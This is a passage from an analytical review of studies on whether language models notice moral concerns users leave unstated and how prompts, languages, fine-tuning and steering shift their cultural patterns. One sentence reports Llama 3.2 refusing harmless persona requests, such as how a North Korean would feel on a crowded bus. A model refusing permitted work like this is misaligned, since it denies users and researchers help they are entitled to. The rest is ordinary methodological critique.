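In most comparisons so far, researchers described an event and asked the model to name an emotion or give a rating. Chatbot users rarely do that. Someone planning a family dinner might ask how long to roast the lamb and mention in passing that everyone will start before Grandad arrives. If that is a slight, the model has to raise it without being asked.

A model could do well on the researchers' questions and still fail to mention Grandad unprompted, because being asked whether an act was wrong is a hint that the act might matter. The young man's colleague could probably have judged the refused plate sensibly if someone had pointed it out to him, but Herman's rules of moral salience have to draw attention to an act before anyone asks about it.

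This differs from the more familiar worry about whether models have good reasons for their moral answers, because a model could have excellent reasons for every verdict it gave and still never mention Grandad to someone who only asked about the lamb. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) separates moral performance, producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, producing them for the right reasons. It also describes what Haas and colleagues call the "facsimile problem", that a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it.

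### How a test does the noticing

The stories in moral tests also make it easy to notice what matters morally. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes how writers include only the morally relevant facts, describe them with words like "steal" and "lie", and end with a dilemma. Because the writers leave out incidental details such as the weather and the furniture, readers assume that every detail is there for a reason.

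Researchers gave 12 published stories to six models and to members of the public, then asked 590 other people to compare the answers in pairs. Four of the models beat the public at identifying the morally important features. In a second experiment, the researchers used 12 unpublished stories with less loaded wording and some irrelevant detail. No model beat the public at identifying the important features of these stories, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model did worse than the public.

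The comparison favoured people, since the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each story but used the first answer from each model. But they did this in both experiments, so it doesn't explain why the models lost their lead. The models may have seen the published stories in training, which would have helped them only in the first experiment. Each experiment used 12 stories, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the added detail.

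Models also assign blame more often when they are instructed to give a verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. When told to give a verdict and then explain it, the models blamed the writer alone in 38.2% of cases. When given only the post, they did so in 9.2% of cases, and 21% of their replies gave no verdict, compared with no more than 2% in two other formats that asked for one. Without instructions, the models mostly offered support and practical advice.

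Another model sorted these free-form replies into verdicts. Two people who checked 100 of them agreed on the exact verdict only 66% of the time, but on whether the reply blamed the writer 89% of the time, so the fall in blame is probably real. The models may still have noticed the writer's fault without mentioning it. These writers had also asked whether they were in the wrong, which someone asking about lamb has not done.

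### A thousand stories with added noise

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (July 2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. Their test, MORPH-1K, uses 1,000 short stories to measure what they call "moral sensitivity", the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. Each story involves one or two of the five concerns that Yu and colleagues looked for inside models (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity). The stories are set in personal relationships, work, wider society and dealings with outsiders.

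In one story, the Patel family gathers every New Year to read a letter from its eldest relative and divide up the care of ageing family members. Anika wants to skip the ritual and pay an agency to provide the care. Her father says the tradition binds the family together, while she feels it pushes the same women into unpaid work.

The researchers gave each story to eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked them to list all its morally relevant features. They then repeated the request with five kinds of noise. In the first three, the story came after an unrelated anecdote that was unpleasant, neutral or pleasant. In the fourth, the story contained extra details, and in the fifth, it came after somebody else's conversation with a chatbot.

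To compare the lists, the researchers turned each feature into numbers that represent its meaning. They matched every feature in one list to the most similar feature in the other and scored how close the two were, with 1 as the closest possible match. They then averaged the scores for each story. As a baseline, they also compared lists from pairs of unrelated stories, which scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model.

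The average similarity between each model's clean and noisy lists was 0.80 to 0.86, and under every kind of noise it was at least about 0.16 above that model's floor. A much smaller model, included as a check, scored at or below the floor under several kinds of noise, so the measure can detect a bad failure. Noise reliably changed the number of features listed in 34 of 40 combinations of model and noise type. Kilov and colleagues think the models were mostly dividing the same concerns into more or fewer items.

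However, the measure could easily miss the loss of one feature. Suppose a model lists six features for the clean version of a story but leaves out the insult to the grandmother for the noisy version. If the other five still match at 0.86 and the insult scores only 0.60, as a feature of an unrelated story would, the average is 0.82, which is within the range the researchers found. They also pooled three answers to each version of a story, so a model had three chances to mention a feature, whereas a user normally reads one reply.

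The researchers acknowledge that a stable list is not necessarily a good one. The scoring doesn't penalize a model that leaves out the insult both with and without noise. They rely on earlier comparisons with people for evidence that models do well on clean stories. But in the 2025 experiments, most of the people who judged the answers lived in North America or the United Kingdom, so they may not have noticed when an answer left out a concern that matters more elsewhere.

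MORPH-1K is therefore good evidence that recent large models can find much the same concerns in a cluttered story when asked. It doesn't test whether they would mention those concerns to Anika if she asked only for help finding an agency.

### Bad smells and moral choices

The unrelated anecdotes in MORPH-1K came from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, February 2026). The researchers placed such anecdotes before moral questions and measured whether the answers changed. In one unpleasant anecdote, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve at a railway station. They took the idea from psychology experiments in which pleasant smells or loud noise affected how willing people were to help.

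One set of questions offered a choice between two actions, one of them clearly better, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. The table gives the average probability of choosing the better action.

| Model | No anecdote | Neutral anecdote | Unpleasant anecdote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
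| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Anecdotes shifted Llama's moral judgements by about 30 percentage points, the result Shaw and colleagues emphasise, but none of the other three models changed that much. The neutral anecdote produced about two-thirds of Llama's fall, so extra text of any kind seems to have disrupted its judgements. GPT-4.1, by far the strongest of the four, hardly changed.

The anecdotes also affected judgements of other people. After an unpleasant anecdote, the average probability that Qwen would call an everyday action wrong rose from 12% to 33%. This resembles disgust at a foul smell spreading to judgements of somebody's conduct, although Qwen only read about the smell. For GPT-4.1, the neutral anecdotes raised that probability more than the unpleasant ones did, so unpleasantness can't explain its result.

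Kilov and colleagues' findings are mostly compatible with Shaw's, although they present them as contrary. One study asked what mattered in a story, and the other asked what to do or whether an act was wrong. A model could list the same concerns after reading about the drunk man and still weigh them differently.

The models and settings differed too. Three of Shaw's four models were small, and in the two-action test they had to answer immediately with a letter. The models in MORPH-1K had time to reason, and Shaw and colleagues found that reasoning reduces the effect of an anecdote without removing it. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect, and increased it for two of them. To find out whether the studies conflict, researchers would have to ask the same models for both a list and a choice, using the same stories and anecdotes.

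### Answers that leave out religion

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, May 2026) presents a benchmark that comes closer to measuring what models leave out of ordinary advice, which neither study did. The researchers had noticed that chatbots often suggest talking to a friend, teacher or coach but rarely to a priest or an imam, and recommend meditation but not prayer. The researchers put 150 questions to 27 models, including "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" and "Is it okay for friends to lie to each other?" The questions don't mention religion, and the models had no other instructions.

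An answer counts as an omission if it mentions no religious idea, practice or leader. A mention doesn't have to be accurate or helpful, and a passing reference in a list is enough. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the answers.

Only 8.4% of the answers mentioned religion. Most models, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Baidu, mentioned it in about 10% of their answers, while xAI's Grok 4.20 did so noticeably more often.

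That percentage exaggerates how often models leave out something people expect, because the researchers kept only the 150 of 343 questions on which the models fell furthest short of people's expectations. To measure those expectations, they asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion. About 32 people rated each question, and the average rating was close to "maybe". Across all 343 questions, models mentioned religion slightly more where people expected it, with a correlation of 0.26.

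Some of the omissions are also debatable. GPT-5.4 lost credit for answering "How old is the universe?" with 13.8 billion years and not mentioning creation stories. When another user asked what to do after a year of mistakes, GPT-5.4 suggested talking to several people, including a "spiritual advisor". The paper presents this answer as having no religious content, but the suggestion should have counted as a passing reference to religion.

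Wingate and colleagues conclude that models bring up religion more readily for abstract questions about death or truth than for practical ones about marriage or grief. But they also report higher scores for grief and lower scores for questions about meaning and ethics, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Their finding that models rarely bring up religion overall is better supported.

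A model that seldom mentions religion might also fail to mention a breach of purity, which falls under Shweder's ethic of divinity. The benchmark doesn't test this, because most of its questions are requests for general advice and contain no such breach.

### Who decided what was relevant

Each of these studies needed someone to decide what a model ought to notice or ignore, and those decisions came from particular places.

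Two other models determined much of the content of MORPH-1K. Claude Opus 4.6 grouped words from an English dictionary of moral terms into themes, and GPT-5.4 wrote stories about those themes. One theme for sanctity combines purity with health and the environment, and its typical words include "planet" and "solar". None of the 11 themes for sanctity and its opposite, degradation, concerns forbidden food. The researchers list the test's Western categories and English-only stories among its limitations.

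What counts as irrelevant also depends on culture. In the noisy version of the Patel story, GPT-5.4 added two details that are supposed to be distractions: Anika is a nurse, and her mother sighs softly. But some families would expect a nurse to look after an ageing relative herself, and the sigh may be the only objection her mother intends to make. A model that listed the sigh would score slightly lower, even though the niece would probably have noticed it too. Two experts checked 30 of the noisy stories and almost always agreed that the additions were irrelevant, but two people with similar backgrounds might agree because they share the same cultural assumptions.

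Shaw and colleagues classed an action as better if it followed ten rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "Do not kill" and "Do not break your promises". None of the rules mentions purity, and respect for elders could count only as part of "Do your duty". The researchers accept that whether something is morally irrelevant is "highly subjective".

Two models also helped choose the 150 questions about religion. Of these, 109 came from real ChatGPT conversations, which the models filtered for questions that a good answer would connect with religion or spirituality. Religious contributors supplied the rest: 26 came from Latter-day Saint sources, seven from Protestant, five from Jewish and three from Catholic ones. Muslim, Hindu and Buddhist communities contributed none, and everyone who rated the questions lived in the United States.

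### A family dinner, scored three ways

In an invented example, a user writes: "I'm cooking for nine on Saturday. We'll eat at seven, though my husband's grandfather can't get here until half past. I'll fry the fish in the pan my mother-in-law keeps for her vegetarian food, because it's the biggest. My sister and I will cook from noon and wash up afterwards so the men can watch the match. What order should I make everything in?"

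The user asks only about timing, but the message mentions three things that might bother someone. The family will start without its oldest member, fish will go into a pan reserved for vegetarian food, and two women will do all the work. The user doesn't present any of these as a problem.

A reply gets one point for each of the three concerns it raises. The scorers need a rule for partial cases. Advice to ask the mother-in-law first, because she may not want fish in her pan at all, would count, but advice to use another pan because fish leaves a smell would not, since that is about flavour. A suggestion to wait for the grandfather out of respect would also count, even if the reply doesn't call the original plan rude.

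Researchers would also need replies from people. They could recruit a few hundred people in each of two societies and ask them to answer the message as they would answer a friend, without telling them that the study is about morality. The table shows how often each group, and each of two models, might raise each concern.

| Who replies | Starting without the grandfather | Fish in the vegetarian pan | Women doing all the work |
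|---|---|---|---|
| People in Society A | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| People in Society B | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| Model 1 | 15% | 20% | 50% |
| Model 2 | 8% | 6% | 2% |

Model 1 plainly resembles Society A. Its percentages differ from A's by 8 points on average and from B's by 38. Model 2 also looks closer to A, at 21 points compared with 35, but only because it rarely raises any concern. It raises the grandfather most often, then the pan, then the work, the same order as Society B. Researchers should therefore report how often a model raises concerns separately from which ones it raises. Otherwise a model that raises few concerns will seem to match whichever society raises fewer, much as a tendency to name an emotion affected the scores in Belay and colleagues' comparison.

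They should also send versions of the message with one problem removed. If the grandfather arrives at seven and the model still recommends making sure he feels included, it probably gives that advice about every dinner. Finally, they should ask the model to list the morally relevant features of the same message. If it lists the pan every time but raises it in only 20% of ordinary replies, it can recognise the concern but usually doesn't bring it up. If it never lists the pan, it may not have learned the concern.

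None of the studies described here makes this comparison. Kilov and colleagues collected no human answers for MORPH-1K, and in their 2025 experiments they asked people directly for the important features. Wingate and colleagues asked Americans what they would expect an answer to contain, which may differ from what they would say to a friend. The students in Chicago and Hiroshima who listed disgusting events also knew which emotion to look for.

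People in Society B might notice the pan at once but not mention it, because correcting a relative's wife about her kitchen would be rude. A model that didn't mention it either would match their responses, and researchers would need to ask a second question afterwards to find out what had bothered people.

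## Whether another language or a named nationality changes the pattern

The woman who planned to fry fish in her mother-in-law's vegetarian pan might have asked for her timetable in Hindi or mentioned that the family lives in Jaipur. If a model has learned many patterns and the context selects one, either clue should make it more likely to mention the pan. The clues may not work equally well. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, for example, got more accurate Mexican and Chilean personas in English than in Spanish.

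Almost any cultural clue in a prompt, such as its language or a named nationality, changes a model's answers a little. This supports the claim that models learn many cultures' patterns only if the answers move towards those of people from that culture.

### Fifteen personas read the same stories

Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, tested nationality with stories from ISEAR, Scherer and Wallbott's survey of students. They took 350 stories from each of 15 countries, 50 for each of seven emotions, for a total of 5,250. Six models read every story as a person from each of the 15 countries and chose the emotion that person would mainly feel, which produced 472,500 answers. An answer was correct if it matched the emotion the student had written about.

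The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on each emotion, combining the share of that emotion's stories the model identified with how often it was right when it named the emotion. Every model scored above 0.93 for joy, but scores for disgust ranged from 0.37 to 0.65, and scores for shame and guilt rarely exceeded 0.65. The models often confused shame with guilt and anger with disgust, and they labelled many kinds of unhappy events as sadness. Scherer's statistical procedure had mixed up the same pairs, so these emotions may be hard to tell apart from a short account.

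The writer's country affected GPT-4o's accuracy more than the persona's nationality did. Average accuracy ranged from 62% for Chinese stories to 80% for Austrian and Malawian ones, but only from 72% to 75% across personas. Matching the persona's nationality to the writer's hardly helped, as GPT-4o averaged 74% over the 15 countries with or without a match. The Chinese persona did best on Chinese stories, with 67%, followed by the American persona, while the Brazilian persona did worst on Brazilian stories.

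This result is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that naming a nationality brings out its pattern, because the scoring is unfair to most of the personas. If the niece had written about the refused plate as a time she was angry, a model playing someone like the young man's colleague should have given a different answer, and the researchers would have marked it wrong. A model that reproduced every culture's pattern perfectly would therefore lose marks whenever the persona and the writer came from different countries.

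Only the matching pairs give a fair test. If GPT-4o knew how people in each country tend to feel, it should have done better on them. Its failure to do so is only weak evidence against retrieval, because many of the stories, such as "When I had a serious argument with a dear person", would probably upset people anywhere. Nobody asked Indians how they would feel about the Swedish students' experiences, so we don't know how much the personas should have differed.

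The gap between writers' countries may not be cultural either. The models read everything in English, and the Chinese stories might be shorter, vaguer or worse translated than the Austrian ones.

### Shame for Asia, fear and joy for Africa

Nationality made a clearer difference when models could answer in their own words. In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) assigned four small models personas of 110 nationalities, 22 from each of five regions. Every persona received the same ISEAR stories, so the differences between personas came from nationality rather than the events.

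The models attributed shame more often to Asia-Pacific personas, and fear, joy and disappointment more often to African ones. They attributed more embarrassment and regret to Western European personas, and more frustration and disgust to Eastern European ones. The models differed on some emotions, such as frustration, which Llama 3.2 associated with Latin America and Mistral with Eastern Europe. Llama also refused some requests, especially for personas from countries such as North Korea and Saudi Arabia, including one about how a North Korean would feel about getting into a crowded bus.

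Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that the models rely on stereotypes, partly because of the reasons the models gave for their answers. One story was about a heated discussion with a spouse over a new house. Llama's Chinese persona was ashamed, because quarrelling went against "the Confucian values of familial unity and cooperation". The Indian persona was frustrated, and explained that such discussions were common in India because of family expectations. The American persona was anxious about where the argument might lead and didn't mention American culture.

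The suspicion is reasonable, because few people quarrelling about a house would explain their feelings by describing their national culture. But the model was instructed to stay "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity", which would encourage such explanations. A model's stated reason also may not be what produced its answer.

The researchers' other evidence is that the models' answers didn't match the students'. When limited to ISEAR's seven emotions, the models answered "shame" for 20% of the American students' shame stories, 34% of the Chinese students' and 65% of the Malawian students'. The models were often wrong, but these figures don't show that a stereotype was the cause. A model that answered "shame" more often for some nationalities would also score higher on their shame stories, whether or not it had learned what shames people there.

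A stereotype can also be right on average. In Boiger and colleagues' diary study, Japanese students reported shame on more days than Americans, so a Japanese persona that is ashamed more often isn't necessarily a caricature. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, explains that naming a country can move a model's answers towards what people there think or towards what others say about them, and that agreement with the national average can't show which has happened.

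Wang had two small models answer 42 questions from the European Social Survey as people from 30 countries. When one model was given only a respondent's age and sex, its average answers put the countries in an order unrelated to the real one, with a median correlation of −0.03. Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, but adding details such as education, income and politics brought no consistent further improvement. The models could not predict how people within a country would differ from each other. They seem to apply one general pattern for each country to everyone there. These patterns were partly accurate, but averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries gave more accurate national figures than either model.

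### Advice for users in ten countries

Advice is closer to what chatbot users ask for. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, wrote ten dilemmas that end with "What should I do?" In one, a newly married woman's husband and both families want her to give up her career. In another, a family says that seeing a therapist would bring shame on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 840 replies for users in ten countries. Some prompts were in the local language (the paper gives the number of languages as seven but lists nine), and some contained a sentence such as "I am from India".

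Two other models scored each reply from 1, strongly collectivist, to 5, strongly individualist. Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a score for the user's country, based on the World Values Survey, a large international poll. The advice was more individualist than the country by an average of 0.76 points. The gap was +1.85 for Nigeria and +0.82 for India, but −0.43 for Japan, where the advice was more collectivist than the country. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models push Western individualism on most users and treat the Japanese according to an outdated stereotype.

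The scoring makes these conclusions doubtful. Both judges knew the user's country, so they could have scored the same advice differently for a Nigerian and a Japanese user. Their scores correlated at only 0.575, and no human checked them.

The survey figures are a more serious problem. The audit uses five survey questions, but four of the question numbers it gives belong to questions on other subjects in the World Values Survey questionnaire.

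| Question | Subject according to the audit | What the survey asks |
|---|---|---|
| Q6 | Religion | How important religion is in your life |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad |
| Q71 | Authority | How much confidence you have in the government |
| Q75 | Gender roles | How much confidence you have in universities |

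The survey's data files use the same numbers, for instance for Q45 in the World Values Survey (2024) record for the United States and Q75 in the World Values Survey (2023) record for Germany. The audit gives China the most collectivist score possible for "authority" and Mexico the most individualist, which looks more like confidence in the government. It may therefore have used the wrong questions, rather than using the right ones and printing the wrong numbers. If so, it compared advice to a wife about her career with her country's confidence in universities.

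The figures also seem to be on a stretched scale. Japan scores exactly 5 on two of the five questions. According to the paper, such values are averages at the end of the survey's own scale, but that would require every Japanese respondent to have given the most extreme answer. These two questions are used for four of the ten dilemmas. No advice can score above 5, so Japan's gap on those four can't be positive. Nigeria scores 1.00 or 1.09 on them, so its gap can hardly be negative.

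We can recover the average score of the advice by adding each country's gap to its average survey figure over the ten dilemmas.

| Country | Average survey figure | Gap | Score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.05 | +1.85 | 3.90 |
| India | 2.22 | +0.82 | 3.04 |
| Germany | 3.51 | +0.68 | 4.19 |
| Japan | 4.11 | −0.43 | 3.68 |

The advice to Nigerians and to Japanese people was about equally individualist. Nearly all of the difference between +1.85 and −0.43 comes from the survey figures, so the reversal for Japan is little evidence of how the models treat Japanese users. India's lower score is better evidence that the context made a difference, although the judges also knew that those users were Indian.

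Even accurate national averages would be a poor standard for advice, because they hide differences within a country, such as those between richer and poorer young adults in Recife. People's attitudes also don't determine what they would tell a friend. A devout Nigerian, for example, might well advise someone with severe anxiety to see a therapist.

Independently of the survey, the audit also used a judge model to score how strongly each reply favoured personal autonomy. The average was about 4.6 out of 5, with high scores for every dilemma. The three assistants seem to tell people to decide for themselves almost regardless of the problem, which could be due to a Western default or a habit from post-training.

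### Ninety societies on the same scale

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) avoided these problems by asking models and people about the same things on the same scale. They had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro predict the average ratings from the earlier survey of 90 societies for all 150 combinations of behaviour and setting.

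All four models misjudged both how much societies differ and which ones mind a behaviour more. The differences they predicted were less than half the real size. For each combination, the researchers also correlated the predicted ratings with the real ones across the 90 societies, and the average correlations were only 0.23 to 0.33.

The models did considerably better on kissing and flirting. Across the 15 behaviours, the more often people objected that a behaviour was vulgar, the more accurately the models ranked societies on it, with a correlation of 0.88. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about these cultural differences. If that is right, models will be most accurate on differences that people already write about, and may be much less accurate on those that people rarely mention, perhaps including what it means to refuse food.

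They also left out the society's name, which gives a fairly direct measure of the default pattern. Three of the models then gave ratings closer to their predictions for the United States than to their predictions for any other society, and for the fourth model the United States was second closest. But when the ratings were compared with real opinion in each society, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest. The default seems to resemble the models' predictions about Americans more than Americans' real opinions, which would fit with six models' failure to imitate white Americans' emotions.

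### Asking in the user's own language

Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of the test in the languages of the original survey, for 16 societies and 30 combinations. The correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12. The predicted differences between societies also grew but remained too small. When the researchers tried four societies in each of four languages, the extra differences were closer to reality for two of the models but not for the other two. A language spoken in many countries does little to identify any one of them. Algerians and Saudis, for example, answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, but no model reproduced that difference in either English or Arabic.

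When prompts in Jeripity Venkata's audit named the user's country, writing them in the local language instead of English made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice didn't change reliably. If language brought out its speakers' own pattern, we would expect all three models' advice to shift the same way. But the shifts are small, and neither would count as reliable after the usual correction for testing three models. The translations came from Google Translate, and the judges may read individualism differently in Hindi than in English.

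Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, provide the best evidence that language matters even when no country is named. They wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects like health, business and education that did not suggest any culture. Five small or medium-sized models answered in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. The researchers translated the answers into English and had another model label each as Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American or Jewish. That model labelled most answers with the culture matching their original language.

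Asking a question in Hindi does bring out something Indian in the answer, but the difference could be superficial, because a sum in rupees or the name of an Indian exam would be enough for the judge to count the answer as Indian. An answer can mention rupees and still give no more weight to an elder's feelings than an answer in English would.

Jain and Chopra also tested whether other changes to the prompt would have the same effect as changing its language. They asked one model factual questions about customs in various countries, and its accuracy varied with the language of the question. Adding random strings of characters lowered its accuracy by about the same amount whichever string they used. This is useful evidence that changing the language affects the model differently from an irrelevant change, although the test covered knowledge rather than advice.

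The judge also rated answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew lower than those in English. It wasn't simply marking Hindi down, because English answers translated into Hindi scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English. Someone who writes in Hindi may get advice that is more Indian but worse.

The effect of language may also depend on how a problem is described. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) reports that the language of a prompt affected a model's style of moral reasoning most when the situation was ambiguous. When the prompt named an institution's failure outright, the association between language and reasoning style fell from 0.105 to 0.059, on a measure where 0 means no association. Both figures are small, but if slights work the same way, a test that calls the refused plate an insult could miss a difference between languages that would appear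 when a user mentions the plate in passing.

### Wording and answer formats

Khan and colleagues also had five models answer 180 opinion questions as people from 15 countries, and the results were much worse. On average, the gap between a model's answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the gap between the answers of people in different countries, so people from another country would generally have been a better guide than the model. When software used some of the human answers to improve the prompt, the ratio fell to 1.94.

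Part of the gap may arise because a model has to choose one of the four answers, whereas a country's figure is presumably an average over many people and so usually lies near the middle of the scale. A typical Japanese respondent, who also has to choose one answer, would be further from the Japanese average than the Brazilian average is. The better prompt helped so much that the models evidently had some relevant knowledge that the first prompt did not bring out.

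In another experiment, Khan and colleagues had the models judge pairs of job-application letters, one rewritten in an individualist tone and the other in a collectivist one. Telling a model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach reliably changed its preference. Asking it to give reasons before its rating did not reliably do so, though it had a large effect when the letters instead contrasted long-term and short-term aims. The researchers regard the three roles as a trivial variation, but a manager and a coach may want different things from a letter, so some of that change could be sensible.

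Wang found a case in which the question format hid what a model had learned. Most of the questions gave the answer scale only as digits, such as 0 to 10, and on some of them the model ranked countries backwards. The reversal disappeared once the prompt described in words what the lowest and highest numbers meant. Unstable answers therefore don't prove that a model has learned no pattern, though a study that used only digits would have reported the opposite of the learned pattern on those questions.

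### What retrieval would look like

A convincing test needs events that people in two countries rank differently, such as those in Kirchner and colleagues' ten stories. The table compares invented results for two models with the students' average ratings, all on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Who answers | Shame in American stories | Shame in Japanese stories |
|---|---|---|
| American students | 3.31 | 1.88 |
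| Japanese students | 2.76 | 3.53 |
| Model 1 as an American | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Model 1 as a Japanese person | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Model 2 as an American | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Model 2 as a Japanese person | 4.2 | 3.0 |

When Model 2 answers as a Japanese person, it rates every story one point more shameful, but it still rates the American stories higher than the others. Its average over the ten stories is higher for the Japanese persona than for the American one, and the students' averages differed in the same direction, so a study that reported only averages might call this cultural knowledge. In the Japanese persona, Model 1 lowers its ratings for one set of stories and raises them for the other, which a general belief that Japanese people are easily ashamed could not produce.

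The researchers would need unpublished stories and should also tell the model that it is Korean or Danish. If either label changed the ratings as much as "Japanese" did, the model would be responding to foreignness in general. Reversing the scale or rewording the question should affect the ratings much less than changing the nationality.

The model's ratings should also vary as people's do. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that naming a country moves a model's answers only part of the way towards those of people in that country, and that the model's answers vary much less than real people's do.

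Even Model 1 would have shown only that it can rate shame when asked. To test whether it takes shame into account without being asked, researchers could send the message about Saturday's dinner in Hindi, or with a mention of Jaipur, and check whether the replies moved towards those of people in Jaipur. Eriksson and colleagues' results for kissing and flirting come closest to showing retrieval so far, but those models were predicting people's opinions, not giving advice.

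## Choosing the pattern deliberately

Suppose a company in Jaipur wants an assistant that warns users before they cook fish in a pan their mother-in-law keeps for vegetarian food. The company could name India in every prompt, but that usually moves a model's answers only part of the way towards those Indians would give, and sometimes towards a stereotype. It could also train the model further, or alter the model's activations while it writes a reply. Researchers have tried both, nearly always with opinions and values rather than shame, disgust or indignation.

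### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on chosen examples, such as local writing, local people's ratings or answers to a local survey. Most researchers can't afford to adjust billions of parameters, so they often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small correction to them. If W is one of the large tables of numbers in the model, the tuned model uses

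W + s × B × A

where s is a fixed number that sets the size of the correction, B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. A table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many.

In 2024, the CultureLLM project trained a separate correction for each culture on questions from the World Values Survey and reworded versions of them. The tuned models got better at tasks such as detecting offensive language. The same year, Yuu Jinnai tested the commonsense morality of models for Japanese users. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026), his main finding was that data reflecting Japanese moral norms helped more than data that was merely in Japanese. This suggests that translating American examples into Hindi would help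 a model less than using examples that reflect the moral norms of Hindi speakers.

In a September 2026 study, Czolgowski and Iyasele examined what happens to other groups when a developer corrects a model for one group. They used one survey question, which asks how important God is in your life on a scale from 1 to 10, and 63 groups defined by country (the United States, China or Slovakia), sex, age and education. Three models answered the question 100 times as a member of each group. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the group's real ones, and divided it by 9, the largest distance possible on that scale. For example, 37% of American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education chose 10, but Bielik, a Polish model, answered 5 about 90% of the time when playing them, a distance of 0.365.

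For two of the models, Bielik and the Chinese model Qwen3, the researchers picked the five groups that each model imitated worst, which were all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen3. They trained each model on its five groups' most common answers to about 200 other survey questions, on subjects such as politics and family, excluding any about religion. Training took less than 15 minutes on one processor. Bielik's answers about God moved closer to the real ones for all five American groups, and for the first group the distance fell to 0.289. The table shows the results for all the groups.

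| Groups that Bielik imitated | Closer to the survey | Further from it | Average change in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans it trained on | 5 | 0 | −16.8% |
| Other Americans | 6 | 6 | +6.3% |
| Slovaks | 20 | 3 | −10.4% |
| Chinese | 3 | 20 | +50.2% |

For Chinese men over 65 with little education, the distance rose by 251%. The five groups Bielik matched worst were all American before training and all Chinese afterwards. A developer who checked only the average over the 58 other groups would have found no statistically reliable change, because the Slovak gains offset much of the Chinese losses.

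Czolgowski and Iyasele offer two explanations that are hard to reconcile. One is that Bielik learned how Americans answer surveys in general and applied this to religion. The other is that training pushed its answers upwards for everybody, which suited religious Americans and Slovaks but was badly wrong for the Chinese, 52% of whom had chosen 1. The second fits the table better. If Bielik had learned something about Americans, its answers for the other 12 American groups should have improved as well, and on average they didn't.

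After training on Chinese answers, Qwen matched Chinese opinion less closely. Its match worsened for four of its five target groups, by 13.9% on average over the five, and for 16 of the other 18 Chinese groups, while it improved for 15 of the 17 American groups. The researchers suspect that the model is too small or that earlier post-training had fixed its tendency to give moderately religious answers. But it also had fewer training examples and started from a worse position, so the cause is uncertain.

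This is only one question, and it concerns belief, but it is still a warning for anyone who hopes to add the niece's sense of what matters to a model without changing its advice to the colleague. The design also limits what such training could achieve. Examples that contain only a group's most common answer teach the model nothing about the people who disagree, and survey answers don't show what people would bring up without being asked. To teach a model to mention the pan unprompted, the company in Jaipur would do better to train it on what local people write back when a friend sends them the plan for Saturday's dinner.

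### Steering by internal representations

Steering, which Sofroniew and colleagues used with emotion vectors, needs no training. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, applied it to two scales that political scientists use to compare countries. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. They turned survey items into dilemmas with two options, such as whether to support replacing a company's religious holidays with elective ones. They recorded a model's activations for each dilemma with one option and then with the other, and averaged the differences:

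v = average of (activations with the secular option − activations with the traditional option)

new activations = old activations + α × v

A positive α makes the model's choices more secular and a negative one makes them more traditional. Raising α above about 0.5 or 0.6 had no further effect.

Dang and colleagues tried to move three small models towards the positions of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. The best method combined steering with a description of a typical citizen taken from survey averages. It brought the models reliably closer to the target country in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and country, but the most steerable model's accuracy on one test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 60.8% to 53.0%. The researchers also gave 65 Vietnamese people both the original survey questions and the dilemmas. People's answers reliably predicted their choices in the dilemmas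 for only six of the ten survey items, so some of the dilemmas may measure something else.

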